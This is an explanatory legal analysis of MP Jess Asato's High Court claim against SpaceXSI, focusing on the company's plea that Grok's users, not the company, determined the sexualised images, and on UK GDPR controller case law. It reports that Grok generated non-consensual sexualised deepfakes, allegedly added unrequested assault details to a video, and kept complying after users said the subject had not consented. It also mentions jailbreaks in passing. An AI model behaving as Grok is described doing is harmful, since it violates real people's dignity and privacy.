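# SpaceXSI's argument in the Asato case that Grok's users, not the company, chose the images

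## The lawsuit and what the company pleads

Jess Asato, the Labour member of Parliament for Lowestoft, is suing SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC (SpaceXSI), the maker of the AI chatbot Grok, over sexualised images and a video of her that Grok generated in January 2026. The case is before the High Court in London, which has not yet ruled. SpaceXSI denies liability, partly on the ground that it did not determine what Grok's users typed. The Next Web's *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* treated the dispute as being about whether the user who types a request or the company behind the generator is the author of the resulting picture. UK courts have not answered that question. Slaughter and May, a London law firm, described the case in June as probably the first in English law over non-consensual intimate deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people.

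Grok answers questions and also makes and edits images. Elon Musk's AI company, then called xAI, launched it in 2023. Many people use it through X, the social network formerly known as Twitter. In January, a user there could tag Grok in a post with a request as short as "put her in a bikini".

The company has changed its name twice since then. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and also owns X. According to ProPakistani's *Elon Musk's xAI Officially Rebrands as SpaceXAI*, Musk disclosed the name SpaceXAI in May, and the company adopted it five months after the purchase. On 4 October Musk posted that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) linked the change to President Trump's push to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Asato's claim therefore names the defendant as X.AI LLC,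 while the company's answer uses SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC.

### From the January images to the October defence

Asato had campaigned for a year and a half for a ban on nudification apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs. Around the new year, users on X began asking Grok to do the same on a very large scale. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 showing children (Computer Weekly, *Lucie Audibert, solicitor in MP Jess Asato's Grok case*).

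On 6 January Asato posted that using AI to undress women without their consent was "sexual assault designed to degrade and humiliate". Users began asking Grok for images of Asato herself on about 11 January. On 12 January she posted that she had not consented and that this was "digital sexual abuse". These dates come from JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images*, which gives the most detailed public account of her claim.

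Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026) summarised an interview in which Asato described the images to *WIRED*. Some showed her in a bikini with exaggerated breasts. Others put her beside a swastika or a hammer and sickle, or in a kitchen, pregnant with quintuplets. The worst, in her account, was a video in which men surround her, chloroform her and lift her skirt. It contained no nudity but implied a sexual assault. She said much of the material was not "nudified" at all, and her complaint was "the lack of consent". The differences matter legally because SpaceXSI gives one answer for the video and another for the pictures it left online.

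Asato filed her claim on 3 June. Her law firm, AWO, called it one of the first to test liability for the design of an AI system, and Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said he supported it "100%". For several weeks the public had little beyond statements from her side. On 28 July, MLex's *UK lawmaker Asato seeks court order to stop xAI's Grok generating deepfakes* (2026) attached a court filing for its subscribers, and other outlets described her particulars of claim, the document that sets out the facts and legal grounds of a claimant's case.

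The defendant replies in a document called the defence. Under the English court rules, the defendant must say which allegations it admits, which it denies and which it wants the claimant to prove, and must give reasons for its denials. An admitted fact needs no proof at trial. SpaceXSI's defence is dated 29 October. The press reported it on 19 and 20 November, and the public knows its contents only from those reports, chiefly a Reuters article that Claims Journal published as *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). The article mentions no hearing date.

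### What Asato claims

Asato sues on two grounds. The first is misuse of private information, an English civil wrong that consists of using information in which a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy, without sufficient justification. The second is breach of data protection law, meaning the UK GDPR (the General Data Protection Regulation that the UK kept after leaving the EU) and the Data Protection Act 2018.

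According to JURIST, the pleading cites five articles of the UK GDPR. Article 5 sets out the basic principles, including that anyone handling personal data must do so lawfully, fairly and transparently. Article 6 requires a lawful basis for each use. Article 9 gives extra protection to sensitive data, such as data about a person's sex life or political opinions. Article 21 gives people a right to object to the use of their data. Article 25 requires controllers to build data protection into the design of their systems. A controller is whoever decides, alone or with others, why and how personal data are used, and most of these duties fall on controllers. Asato pleads that the company was the controller both for the way it designed, trained and instructed Grok and for the images it published.

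Her case is thus about decisions that the company took before any user typed her name. When she launched the claim she called Grok's ability to make such images "a design choice by its creators", in a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *British Lawmaker Sues Musk's xAI Over Sexualized Grok Images* (2026). The particulars point to several such choices:

- Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model and that apply to every user's request, allegedly told it that there were "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and that it should "assume good intent". Asato's lawyers say that Grok therefore processed requests which other chatbots would refuse.
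- The company allegedly weakened earlier safety filters.
- From about 9 January it allegedly moved Grok's "spicy mode" behind a paid subscription, which on her account left the feature running for anyone willing to pay.

Asato also says that the video, which someone made from a television interview she had given, includes elements that no user requested, such as the pulling up of her clothing. Whether a user's prompt asked for these elements or Grok added them could turn out to be the most important factual issue in the case. If she proves that Grok added them, then no user chose those parts of the video, which is the worst item.

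The court has not tested any of Asato's allegations, and proving them may not be easy. Lucie Audibert, a solicitor at AWO, told Computer Weekly in July that Asato and her lawyers had "very limited information" about how Grok works, because AI companies disclose so little about their systems.

Asato asks the court to declare that the company acted unlawfully. She also seeks damages, including aggravated damages (extra compensation for the manner in which a defendant committed the wrong), and compensation under Article 82 of the UK GDPR. Finally, she wants a compliance order under section 167 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which would require SpaceXSI to delete every copy of the images and "implement effective and permanent technical measures" so that Grok can neither generate images of her nor train on her data. AWO had said in June that she would seek an order to stop further illegality,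 and the July documents set out its wording and statutory basis.

### What SpaceXSI answers

SpaceXSI denies any breach of Asato's privacy or data protection rights. Claims Journal reports four points from the defence:

- On data protection, the company says that it did not breach her rights, including because it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts".
- On privacy, it says of the images it allowed to stay online that "reasonable and sensible persons" would take them to be "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible", and not realistic. It concludes that Asato has no reasonable expectation of privacy in them.
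- It says that it removed AI-generated images of her that breached its terms, the chloroform video among them.
- It says that she is not entitled to the order she wants.

SpaceXSI uses the sentence about prompts to respond to the data protection claim. Nothing in the reporting shows the company using it against the claim for misuse of private information, or pleading generally that only users can be liable. The word "including" implies that the company has other answers to the data protection claim that the press has not described. The sentence also covers only the content of prompts, so it could be true even if the company determined much of what Grok produced in response.

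The company's argument that the images are too implausible to engage Asato's privacy does not depend on who asked for them. Her lawyers anticipated this argument. In July Audibert expected the parties to contest whether a deepfake is an image of the victim in which she has an expectation of privacy. Her side held that a picture made to look exactly like someone, in order to degrade or harm her, does misuse her private information. The two positions are less directly opposed than they seem, since Audibert was describing close likenesses and the company is describing implausible pictures. Much may depend on which images the court considers.

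It is harder to see what the removals are meant to establish. Taking the video down may limit the harm and bear on whether the court should make an order, but it does not answer the complaint that Grok created and published the video. The company's terms are its own rules for users, and a picture can comply with them and still be unlawful. The accounts of the removals also seem to conflict. Computer Weekly's *Labour MP Jess Asato launches legal action over Grok deepfakes* reports that AWO said in June it had already secured the removal of the offending images, whereas the defence refers to images that the company chose to leave up. The two sides may mean different sets of images.

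Asato responded in a press statement on 19 November. "SpaceX SI wants to have it both ways," she said. According to her, the company admits that it built the model, reworded users' requests, added graphic details of its own and gathered pictures from all over the internet, and that the results went out through an account it controlled. She said it still presents itself as a "neutral bystander".

If the defence contains those admissions, they would help her more than anything else in the reporting, because she would no longer have to prove from outside how Grok works. But Claims Journal quotes them from her statement, which paraphrases the defence. The company might have admitted, for example, that software expands short requests, but not that it added anything graphic. "Neutral bystander" also appears to be her phrase, not the company's.

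### From "users wrote the prompts" to "only users are liable"

The user-responsibility argument holds that the people who typed the prompts, and not the developer, answer in law for what the AI produced. To get there from the sentence in the defence, SpaceXSI would need four propositions:

1. Users wrote the prompts.
2. So the company did not decide how Asato's personal data were used.
3. So the company committed no wrong itself.
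4. So the users alone answer for the images.

In its defence, SpaceXSI reportedly asserts that users determined the prompts, and offers this as a reason why it did not breach data protection law. The reporting does not explain how the first claim supports the second. The most natural argument is that SpaceXSI was not the data controller, so this report sets out that version. Everything beyond the reported claims is an argument that SpaceXSI could make.

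Asato's own case is that users wrote prompts, but she disputes that their words alone determined the images. She says that the company's system rewrote requests, a step in which a language model expands or changes what the user typed before the image model receives it. If so, both the user and the system contributed to the text that produced a given image, and the defence's phrase "the relevant users' prompts" covers only the user's part.

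A user who asks for a picture of Asato in a bikini has chosen the person and the theme, but the company chose which requests Grok would fulfil and what standing instructions it ran under. Data protection law allows for joint controllers, two or more parties who together decide why and how data is used, so a finding that users made some of those decisions would leave open whether the company made some too.

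If the court finds that SpaceXSI was not a controller, most of the data protection claim would be at serious risk of failing. Misuse of private information is a separate wrong that does not depend on who the controller was, so the company would still need to answer that claim. It has reportedly argued that the images are obviously fictitious. It might also argue that the user, not the company, "used" any private information, but the press has not reported such a plea.

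The last inference, that only users are liable, is the weakest. English law can hold several people liable for the same harm, so a user's liability does not by itself clear the company. The businesses behind Grok have publicly emphasised users' responsibility from the start. On 3 January, before anyone had made the images of Asato, X's safety account blamed users for prompting Grok to produce child sexual abuse material and warned them of suspensions and legal consequences, as Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reported. Musk posted the same month that people who make illegal content with Grok would be treated like people who upload it, and in July xAI sued an American user. In each case, X, Musk or xAI held users responsible without saying that nobody else was.

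SpaceXSI's privacy argument also fits poorly with the idea that users are responsible for everything. If Asato has no reasonable expectation of privacy in an implausible picture, the user who asked for it did not misuse her private information either. If the company won on that point, neither it nor the user would be liable to her for misuse of private information over the images that stayed online.

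## How a request to Grok becomes a published image

The way Grok worked in January 2026 determined how much the user's prompt shaped each picture. In the shortest route, a user on X replied to a photograph, tagged the @grok account and typed a few words, and the account replied in the same thread with an altered picture.

Grok makes the picture and posts it in the replies to the victim's own post. In Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford University, called this "a one-stop shop" for sexual abuse and said the abuser could be certain that the victim would see the picture. People who used the older nudification apps had to make the picture elsewhere, download it and return to the social network to share it. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University who works on image-based sexual abuse, uses the term "chatbot-driven"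 abuse, which fits a case where the chatbot both makes and delivers the picture.

xAI's own documents describe some of the steps between the tag and the reply, and Asato's allegations describe others, so the evidence is uneven.

| Step | What the user sets | What the company sets | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The words and the person they concern | Where people can tag Grok | Both sides' reported positions |
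| Standing instructions | Nothing | The system prompt | xAI's published prompts; passages in the particulars |
| Rewriting | The original words | The model that expands them | xAI's developer guide of April 2025; Asato's allegation |
| Source picture | Usually the photograph | How the system retrieves it | xAI's current developer guide; Asato's statement |
| Generation | Any mode the user picks | The image or video model, and what each mode does | Developer guides; complaints about "spicy mode" |
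| Filtering | Nothing, unless the user evades the filter | What the filter blocks | Asato's allegation; the January restrictions |
| Posting | The thread | The @grok account | Pfefferkorn's description; Asato's statement |

The last row applies only to people who tagged @grok. X also put an "Edit image with Grok" button on photographs, according to *Summons in Summary Proceedings* (2026), with which Offlimits, a Dutch organisation against online sexual abuse, began its case against xAI and X in February. The button took users to the Grok app or website, where they could press "Share on X", which drafted a post containing the picture, and then "Post".

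A user who shared a picture from the app saw it before deciding to publish it. A user who tagged @grok apparently did not, because Pfefferkorn describes the picture as going straight into the thread. Asato's claim that the company published images of her is therefore much easier to support for pictures posted by @grok than for those shared from the app. Her statement that the company published the results "from an account it controls" suggests she means @grok, but the reporting does not specify how each image of her was published.

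### Requested content and added content

The user normally chooses the photograph by tagging Grok in a reply to it. According to xAI's *Image & Video Overview*, its current guide for outside developers, dated November 2026, an edit needs a source picture and a written description of the change. The guide covers a paid developer service, not the @grok account, but an edit made in reply to a photograph has to start from the same two things.

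Asato also says the company "pulled images from across the internet". She may mean training, when the model learned from a large collection of pictures. Or she may mean that the system searched for photographs of her when a user supplied only her name. The second reading would do more to weaken the argument that users chose the images, because the company would then have found the personal data as well as altered it.

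xAI's own explanation is clearest on rewriting. Apidog's *Image Generations*, a third-party copy of the company's developer guide from April 2025, explains that a chat model revises each prompt before the image model receives it. The guide's example is harmless. A user types "A cat in a tree". The chat model turns those five words into more than eighty, describing a 3D render of a grey cat with green eyes, on a thick branch in a suburban backyard, with a light breeze in its fur and a few clouds behind it. The image model works from the longer text.

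Requested content is anything in an image that the user asked for in the prompt, such as the cat and the tree. Added content is anything the system supplied unasked, such as the green eyes, the backyard and the breeze.

Every generated picture includes details that the prompt did not specify, because a few words cannot specify everything. The April 2025 service let developers request up to ten pictures from one prompt, which would be pointless if the prompt fully determined the picture. But added details such as the wallpaper in a room do little to help Asato. She needs added details that bear on her complaint, which in practice means ones that made an image more sexual or more degrading.

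The guide is only indirect evidence about her images. It describes an older model, which xAI offered to developers nine months earlier, and the November 2026 guide does not mention rewriting. The old guide would matter little if the defence does admit what Asato says it admits about rewriting.

The April 2025 service returned the rewritten prompt to the developer with the image. If the @grok system kept similar records, comparing the user's words with the rewritten prompt and the finished image could settle where most of the image's features came from. SpaceXSI would hold those records, and Asato could seek them when the two sides exchange documents before a trial.

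### One video or two

Press reports describe the worst item differently, so there may have been more than one. JURIST's summary of the particulars describes one "Sexual Assault Video" and does not mention chloroform. Claims Journal quotes a description of a video of Asato "being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault". Tomlinson (2026), in *Labour MP launches legal against against Elon Musk's AI firm*, refers to a video of her being drugged.

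None of the accounts mentions a second video. Asato described the group of men, the chloroform and the lifted skirt to *WIRED* as parts of the same scene, so the accounts almost certainly describe one video but emphasize different details. If so, the video with the allegedly added content is the one SpaceXSI says it removed for breaking its terms.

A video leaves more for the system to fill in than a still picture does. According to xAI's current guide, the video starts from a still image, and a text prompt describes what should happen next. The model has to generate all the movement. If a user asked only for men to drug Asato, the model would have added the pulling up of her clothing, and the company would have trouble attributing that to the user.

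SpaceXSI could reply that the user had set up an assault and the model merely continued it. That is a fair point about how much blame the user deserves, but SpaceXSI would be conceding that the model, not the user, determined what happened to her clothes. The prompt is not public, but if the user did ask for that detail, in whatever words, her allegation about it is false.

### What the standing instructions allowed

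SpaceXAI almost certainly writes the system prompt. On the code-sharing site GitHub, it lists a public collection of the prompts for its chat assistant and the @grok account.

The particulars allege that the model's instructions included the phrases "no restrictions on adult sexual content" and "assume good intent". The second matters when a request is ambiguous, as requests to alter photographs nearly always are. A short request to change a woman's clothes doesn't show whether she agreed. A cautious system would decline or ask. A model told to assume good intent gives the user the benefit of the doubt, and if adult sexual content is unrestricted, the sexual nature of the result is no reason to refuse.

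xAI's instructions also pointed the other way in places. Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* examined safety rules that the company had published on GitHub and had last updated about two months before the January scandal. xAI ranked these rules above any other instructions. They barred Grok from helping with requests that "clearly intend to engage" in creating or distributing child sexual abuse material. The direction to assume good intent appeared in the same rules, along with the advice that the word "girl" does not necessarily mean a child.

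Grok's instructions have existed in more than one version. In one, permission for adult sexual content directly follows an instruction to decline once a user is explicitly seeking sexual content of a minor. In another, the permission covers only "fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes". The word "fictional" would have given the model no clear reason to refuse requests for sexual images of real people, because a generated picture of a real woman is always fiction in one sense. SpaceXSI could still use the word to argue that it never allowed Grok to sexualise real people, but its own defence calls the pictures of Asato "fictitious".

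The protections that Ars Technica quotes are for children, and Asato is an adult.

The system prompts xAI published may not match the ones it was using. In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that xAI had blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on a line in its system prompt, but that line was missing from the history of the published prompts, which xAI was updating by hand. Asato will need the version in use when users began asking for images of her.

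The system prompt governs the language model that reads the request. The picture comes from a separate video model, which may never receive those instructions. The system prompt could therefore be evidence of why Grok accepted a request without explaining what the video model drew.

### Modes, suggestions and filters

xAI made other choices that shaped the output more directly. It released Grok Imagine, a generator of pictures and short videos, in August 2025. Users who wanted to turn a generated picture into a video had four options, one of which was "Spicy", according to a complaint that month by the Consumer Federation of America (2025), a US consumer group. An xAI employee wrote in a post, since deleted, that the mode "can do nudity". Someone who presses "Spicy" has certainly chosen something, but the company decides what the button does. Two Democratic attorneys general in the United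 States are now suing several of Musk's companies, alleging that the mode was "built to produce nudity", as Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reported in November.

Offlimits also alleges that Grok suggested ways to make pictures sexual. This would be awkward for SpaceXSI, because if a user simply accepted such a suggestion, the company's own system would have written the "prompt". Nobody has reported that this happened with Asato. Offlimits also quotes Grok's explanation of what spicy mode allows, but this is poor evidence because a chatbot can be wrong about the product it belongs to.

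The company also decided how easy it was to use photographs of real people. When the consumer groups first complained, Grok Imagine was a standalone app and using real photographs took some effort, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026). By January, users only had to tag Grok under somebody's photograph.

Filters are software, separate from the instructions, that blocks a request or a finished picture regardless of how the language model responds. Asato alleges that xAI weakened its earlier filters. The public evidence for this is second-hand. Computer Weekly, citing CNN, reports that Musk asked staff in 2025 to loosen Grok's restrictions because he was "unhappy about over-censoring", and that three members of the safety team left soon afterwards. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, claims in a US lawsuit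 that he complained repeatedly about the company's neglect of safety and that it fired him before he could present his findings. Neither account identifies a filter that changed or connects a change to the images of Asato.

SpaceXSI can answer that its rules forbade the worst of these images. According to the newsletter article *When Grok Becomes A Liability*, the company's acceptable use policy bans "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner". In July, xAI sued a user, a South Carolina man accused of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*).

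Some users try to get around safeguards with "jailbreaks", requests worded to get a model to break its rules, and xAI instructed Grok to resist them. When a user does this, the company has a much better case that the user is responsible for the picture. But nothing in the reporting suggests that the people who targeted Asato needed a jailbreak. Plain requests of a few words worked for others in January, and Offlimits says its researchers used the same kind of request to get nude versions of clothed photographs of people who had agreed to the test.

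xAI's ban on pornographic likenesses would cover nudity and perhaps the chloroform video. On an ordinary reading, it does not cover a bikini picture, let alone one of Asato pregnant in a kitchen. The ban was also a rule for users. If Asato is right about the system prompt, Grok was still free to make the pornographic images of others that xAI told users not to request.

### The scale of the images and the January restrictions

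The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of three million sexualised images covers 29 December 2025 to 8 January 2026, according to Computer Weekly. That is more than 11,000 an hour. About 23,000 of the images, or roughly 87 an hour, were said to show children, which is less than one per cent of the total.

The centre's figures are estimates, and Computer Weekly repeats them without the sample, the method or the margin of error, so they are best read as an order of magnitude. As Computer Weekly reports it, the centre estimated how many images were sexualised and how many depicted children. The campaigners and organisations who backed Asato in a joint statement went further and called all three million images "non-consensual", and Offlimits wrote that the 23,000 "qualify as" child sexual abuse material. But some of the adults may have agreed, or may not have been real people, and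 whether a picture of a child is illegal depends on what it shows.

Even if the true total were a tenth of the estimate, the company would almost certainly have known by 11 January what people were using Grok for. It may have had much longer to notice. Common Sense Media (2026), a US organisation that reviews technology for families, found that people had been making sexually explicit deepfakes with the @grok account since the summer of 2025. The volume is much weaker evidence of who determined the images than of what the company knew. Three million pictures also imply a very large number of requests that users chose to make, and the estimate doesn't include how many other requests Grok refused.

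The 11-day period ended when xAI restricted the feature to paying users. Users began asking for images of Asato about three days later. If the restriction worked and covered the route they used, those users were paying subscribers.

In mid-January, xAI announced broader restrictions. It said it had restricted image editing and blocked users from generating people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal", and it promised "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity. The announcement is some of the best public evidence about who controls Grok's images because, if the block worked, the same prompt could produce different results before and after it. Tying the block to local law may have mattered in the UK, where creating a non-consensual intimate image became a crime only in February, although sharing one was already a crime.

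SpaceXSI might argue that being able to refuse a picture is not the same as choosing it, just as a print shop that can turn jobs away isn't the author of the jobs it accepts. The comparison is imperfect because Grok rewrites users' requests and generates the pictures itself. Whether data protection law looks for this kind of control is a separate question.

Reuters tested the new limits in early February and found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even when the user had explicitly warned that the subject did not consent. Claims Journal's summary of the test does not give the number of requests or refusals, so it cannot support a failure rate. Still, the warnings make the result worse for the company than an ordinary filter failure would be. An instruction to assume good intent might explain why Grok complies when a user does not mention consent, but it cannot explain why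 Grok complied after the user said there was none. X and xAI did not address Reuters' detailed questions about such material.

NBC reported in April that people were still using the feature to make sexualised deepfakes. In June, *WIRED* found sexualised images, some photorealistic, of celebrities and a politician among the public creations on Grok Imagine, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

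SpaceXSI could argue that a company does not choose, in any ordinary sense, a kind of image it has tried to block, and that these failures suggest it had less control over Grok than Asato alleges. The timing weakens this argument because xAI announced the block only in mid-January, after users had begun asking for images of Asato.

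## Whether SpaceXSI is a data controller for the images

Data protection law puts its main duties on the controller, so the company's sentence about prompts matters most here. The company can say it never owed Asato these duties if users alone decided why and how to use her personal data, but it owed her the duties if it made any of those decisions, alone or with the users.

No English court had applied data protection law to the output of a generative model when Slaughter and May (2026) reviewed the claim in June. The judge will have to rely on a definition of "controller" that predates image generators, EU judgments about search engines, Facebook pages and classified advertisements, and the UK regulator's guidance. These make it likely that the company was a controller for at least some of the processing of Asato's pictures, though it is harder to say how much.

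### Personal data, controllers and processors

Article 4 of the UK GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person" (quoted in Fieldfisher's *Article 4 Definitions*). A photograph of Asato plainly qualifies.

It is less obvious that a fake picture is personal data. SpaceXSI already argues on privacy that the pictures are fictitious, and it could similarly argue here that a picture of something that never happened contains no information about Asato. This would probably fail. Article 5 obliges controllers to keep personal data accurate and to correct or erase what is wrong, and that duty would be pointless if false information could not be personal data.

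The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) also reads "any information" broadly. In *X v Russmedia Digital SRL, Inform Media Press SRL* (2025), it repeated that the phrase covers opinions as well as facts, and that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. The users chose Asato because of who she is, and the pictures look like her. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, seems to agree. When it announced its investigation into Grok, the ICO (2026) listed creating manipulated imagery of real people as an example of high-risk processing.

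"Processing" covers almost anything a person can do with data, including collecting, storing, retrieving, altering and publishing it. Turning one photograph into another and posting the result involves several of these operations, and the controller may differ from one to the next.

The official UK text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) defines the controller as whoever, "alone or jointly with others, determines the purposes and means" of the processing, meaning why and how it is done. Parties who decide these together are joint controllers. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf and on its instructions, as a payroll company does for an employer. Processors have some duties of their own, but far fewer than controllers.

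### How the company could argue that users were the controllers

The company's best route from the users' prompts to the absence of any breach is probably to concentrate on a single picture.

Nobody was using the photograph of Asato to make anything until a user typed a request. The user chose her and the photograph, asked for the bikini, and had whatever motive there was. The company ran a general tool that would have handled a holiday photo in the same way, and nobody there needed to know that she existed. On this view, the user decided why the data were used and everything about how they were used that was specific to Asato.

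Most people would accept this argument for ordinary software. A company that sells a photo editor does not become a controller each time a customer alters a picture of a neighbour. The ICO accepts the general idea too. Its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, on who is responsible for personal data when several parties build and use a model, lists as one possibility that the developer plays no role in the processing because it has merely made a product that others use.

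That description suits Grok badly, because the images are altered within a service that SpaceXSI operates, not by software on the user's own machine. SpaceXSI might do better to argue that it was the users' processor, altering images on their instructions, but it would then have to explain the alleged rewriting of their prompts. The ICO says that a processor may choose its own hardware or security arrangements but may not make overarching decisions about the processing. If Grok expanded a few words into a long description, as Asato alleges, it is difficult to say that the company only did as the user told it.

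The bigger obstacle is the phrase "alone or jointly with others". Showing that users decided a great deal helps the company only if it can also show that it made no decisions that would make it a controller, and the defence's sentence about prompts does not show that.

### What the binding cases decided

The High Court explained in *Good Law Project Ltd v Reform UK Party Ltd* that the UK GDPR is a version of the EU regulation that became part of English law after Brexit. Under the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018, rulings that the EU's Court of Justice gave before the end of 2020 still bind the High Court, although the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court can depart from them. English judges may take later rulings into account but do not have to follow them.

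On that basis, four of the relevant cases are binding. The CJEU decided all four under the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced. But the directive defined a controller in essentially the same words, and the court still relies on these cases when interpreting the GDPR.

The oldest is *Google Spain* (2014). Mario Costeja González objected that a Google search for his name led to old newspaper notices about the auction of his property to pay debts. Google said it had not written those pages and did not control the data in them. The court held that Google was still the controller of its own activity, which was finding, indexing and listing the information. It said that excluding a search engine because it did not control other people's pages would defeat the purpose of defining "controller" broadly.

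In *Google Spain*, the person who typed Costeja's name chose whose data to look up, but the court still found that Google was a controller. SpaceXSI can answer that Google had gathered and indexed the data before anyone searched, whereas the picture of Asato did not exist until a user asked for it. That difference is real, but it doesn't obviously help the company, because it means Grok created something new rather than finding existing information as Google did.

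The CJEU's *Judgment in Case C-210/16* (2018), an official summary of the court's *Wirtschaftsakademie* ruling on joint control, describes a German education company that ran a page on Facebook. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about them, on terms the company could not negotiate. A German regulator ordered the company to close the page because nobody had told visitors about the data collection. The company replied that it had neither commissioned nor controlled the processing, which was Facebook's.

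The court disagreed. It held that the company took part in determining the purposes and means by setting parameters for the statistics, such as the audience it wanted to know about, and that using somebody else's platform did not excuse it.

Asato can apply the idea about parameters to the system prompt, the filters and the modes. If choosing which statistics to receive is enough to make a page owner a joint controller, choosing what an image generator will do to photographs of real people looks like more than enough. But the page owner wanted those statistics, and SpaceXSI will say that it did not want pictures of Asato.

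*Jehovan todistajat*, decided a month later, deals with a situation closer to that one. Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland went from door to door and made notes about the people they met. The religious community said it had not required the notes and did not see them. The court held that the community could be a joint controller with its members, even without access to the data, because it organised, coordinated and encouraged the preaching. The court took the same view in a 2019 case about Facebook's "Like" button, according to Inside Privacy's *CJEU rules that Facebook and website operators are joint controllers*.

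The individual preachers decided whom to write about and what to write, much as Grok's users decided whom to put in a picture. The community could still be a controller. The court also set out its working test in that judgment. Under this test, a party that influences the processing for its own purposes, and so takes part in determining the purposes and means, may be a controller. The important words for SpaceXSI are "for its own purposes". The community and its members both wanted to spread their faith, and the notes served that aim. A company that sells an image generator has much less of a shared purpose with a user who wants to degrade an MP.

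### The limit in Fashion ID

*Fashion ID* (2019) is the most useful binding case for the company. The CJEU's *Judgment in Case C-40/17* (2019), again an official summary, describes a German clothes retailer that put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook even if they didn't click it or have a Facebook account. The retailer gained publicity from the button, and Facebook gained data. The court held that the retailer could be a joint controller with Facebook for collecting and sending the data, but was not, in principle, a controller for what Facebook did with it afterwards.

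A court has to look at each data-processing operation separately. Bird & Bird's *CJEU Fashion ID Case* described this as a granular approach, after two judgments that had taken a wide view of joint control. SpaceXSI could accept that it is the controller for training its models and running Grok generally, but deny that it is the controller when a user has Grok alter a photograph of Asato.

SpaceXSI has difficulty relying on *Fashion ID* because the retailer in that case escaped responsibility for work that Facebook did later, whereas in Asato's case the company did the later work itself. The user chose a photograph and submitted a request, roughly as the retailer passed data to Facebook, and Grok then altered the photograph. If anyone can use *Fashion ID* to disclaim responsibility for what happened next, it is more naturally the user, at least for details the user did not request.

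Despite this comparison, Asato still has to show that the company made decisions about altering the images and had its own purposes for doing so, because a processor can do all the work without being a controller.

### Russmedia and the argument about content

The closest judgment is *Russmedia*, which does not bind the High Court. Russmedia ran a Romanian website for classified advertisements. An anonymous user posted an advertisement that falsely said a woman offered sexual services and used her photographs and telephone number without her consent. Russmedia deleted it after she complained, but other websites had already copied it. She sued, and a Romanian appeal court asked the CJEU what Russmedia had been obliged to do.

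The court held that Russmedia was a joint controller of the publication, even though it accepted most of the facts SpaceXSI would want to rely on. It accepted that the anonymous user had "principally determined" the purposes and means, and that Russmedia had no actual influence on the advertisement's content and did not know it was false.

Russmedia helped determine the purposes of the processing because it published advertisements for its own commercial ends, and its terms let it copy, modify, pass on or remove them without giving a reason. It did not need to share the user's harmful purpose. It also helped determine the means by providing the marketplace. An operator that sets how advertisements appear, for how long and under which headings helps determine how the data are published.

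The court also said that an operator cannot avoid liability as a controller "on the ground that it has not itself determined the content" of an advertisement. Excluding the operator from the definition of a controller for that reason alone would contradict the definition's wording and its aim of protecting people effectively. SpaceXSI's defence uses nearly the same wording as the ground the court rejected, but refers to prompts instead of an advertisement. Jahangir (2026) reported in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* that an Amsterdam court had already treated xAI as a controller on similar reasoning.

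An English judge could easily apply the judgment's reasoning on the definition of a controller, because the UK definition has the same wording. The judgment also relies on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which the UK did not keep. That matters less for the definition than for the demanding duties the court went on to impose, such as identifying sensitive advertisements before publication and checking who had placed them. The judgment's reach is also disputed within the EU. Woods (2025), in *Image rights and false claims*, noted that some commentators question whether its points apply to other situations.

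SpaceXSI could fairly distinguish *Russmedia* on two grounds. The case is about publishing, so it has little direct bearing on who controls the making of a picture. The court also relied on commercial purposes that went "beyond the mere provision of a service" to the user. Any processor that charges for its service has a commercial purpose in the loose sense, so if a subscription fee were enough to make a company a controller, hardly any would be processors.

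Asato therefore needs evidence that the company used the pictures for something more than answering the user. She alleges that it moved "spicy mode" behind a paid subscription, which would mean it made money from the feature, but a processor can charge too. Stronger evidence would be that the company used pictures to train later models, or wanted @grok's public replies to attract people to the product. The second is easy to believe, since everyone who reads the thread sees what Grok can do. The reporting does not show what the company pleads on either point.

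SpaceXSI's own terms may provide some of the evidence that it is a data controller. The CJEU said that an operator's terms can help to prove its influence, and it treated Russmedia's right to remove advertisements as one of the relevant powers. SpaceXSI relies on its terms to explain why it took down the chloroform video. By stressing that it polices the pictures, the company makes it easier to argue that it influences their publication.

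### The regulator's guidance

The ICO published its analysis of generative AI for consultation in August 2024 and warned that this was "emerging thinking". A court does not have to follow the analysis, but it is the most detailed official view in the UK.

To identify the controller, the ICO asks who has "genuine, real-life influence and control over the purposes and means", regardless of what a contract calls the parties. A company that builds a model and offers it to the public itself, for example as a chatbot, will be a controller for "a lot of the processing activities" both during development and once the model is on offer. In one of the ICO's examples, a company collects training data, builds a base model, fine-tunes it and develops a consumer application with it. The ICO treats the company as the controller at all four steps because it alone decides the purposes and means.

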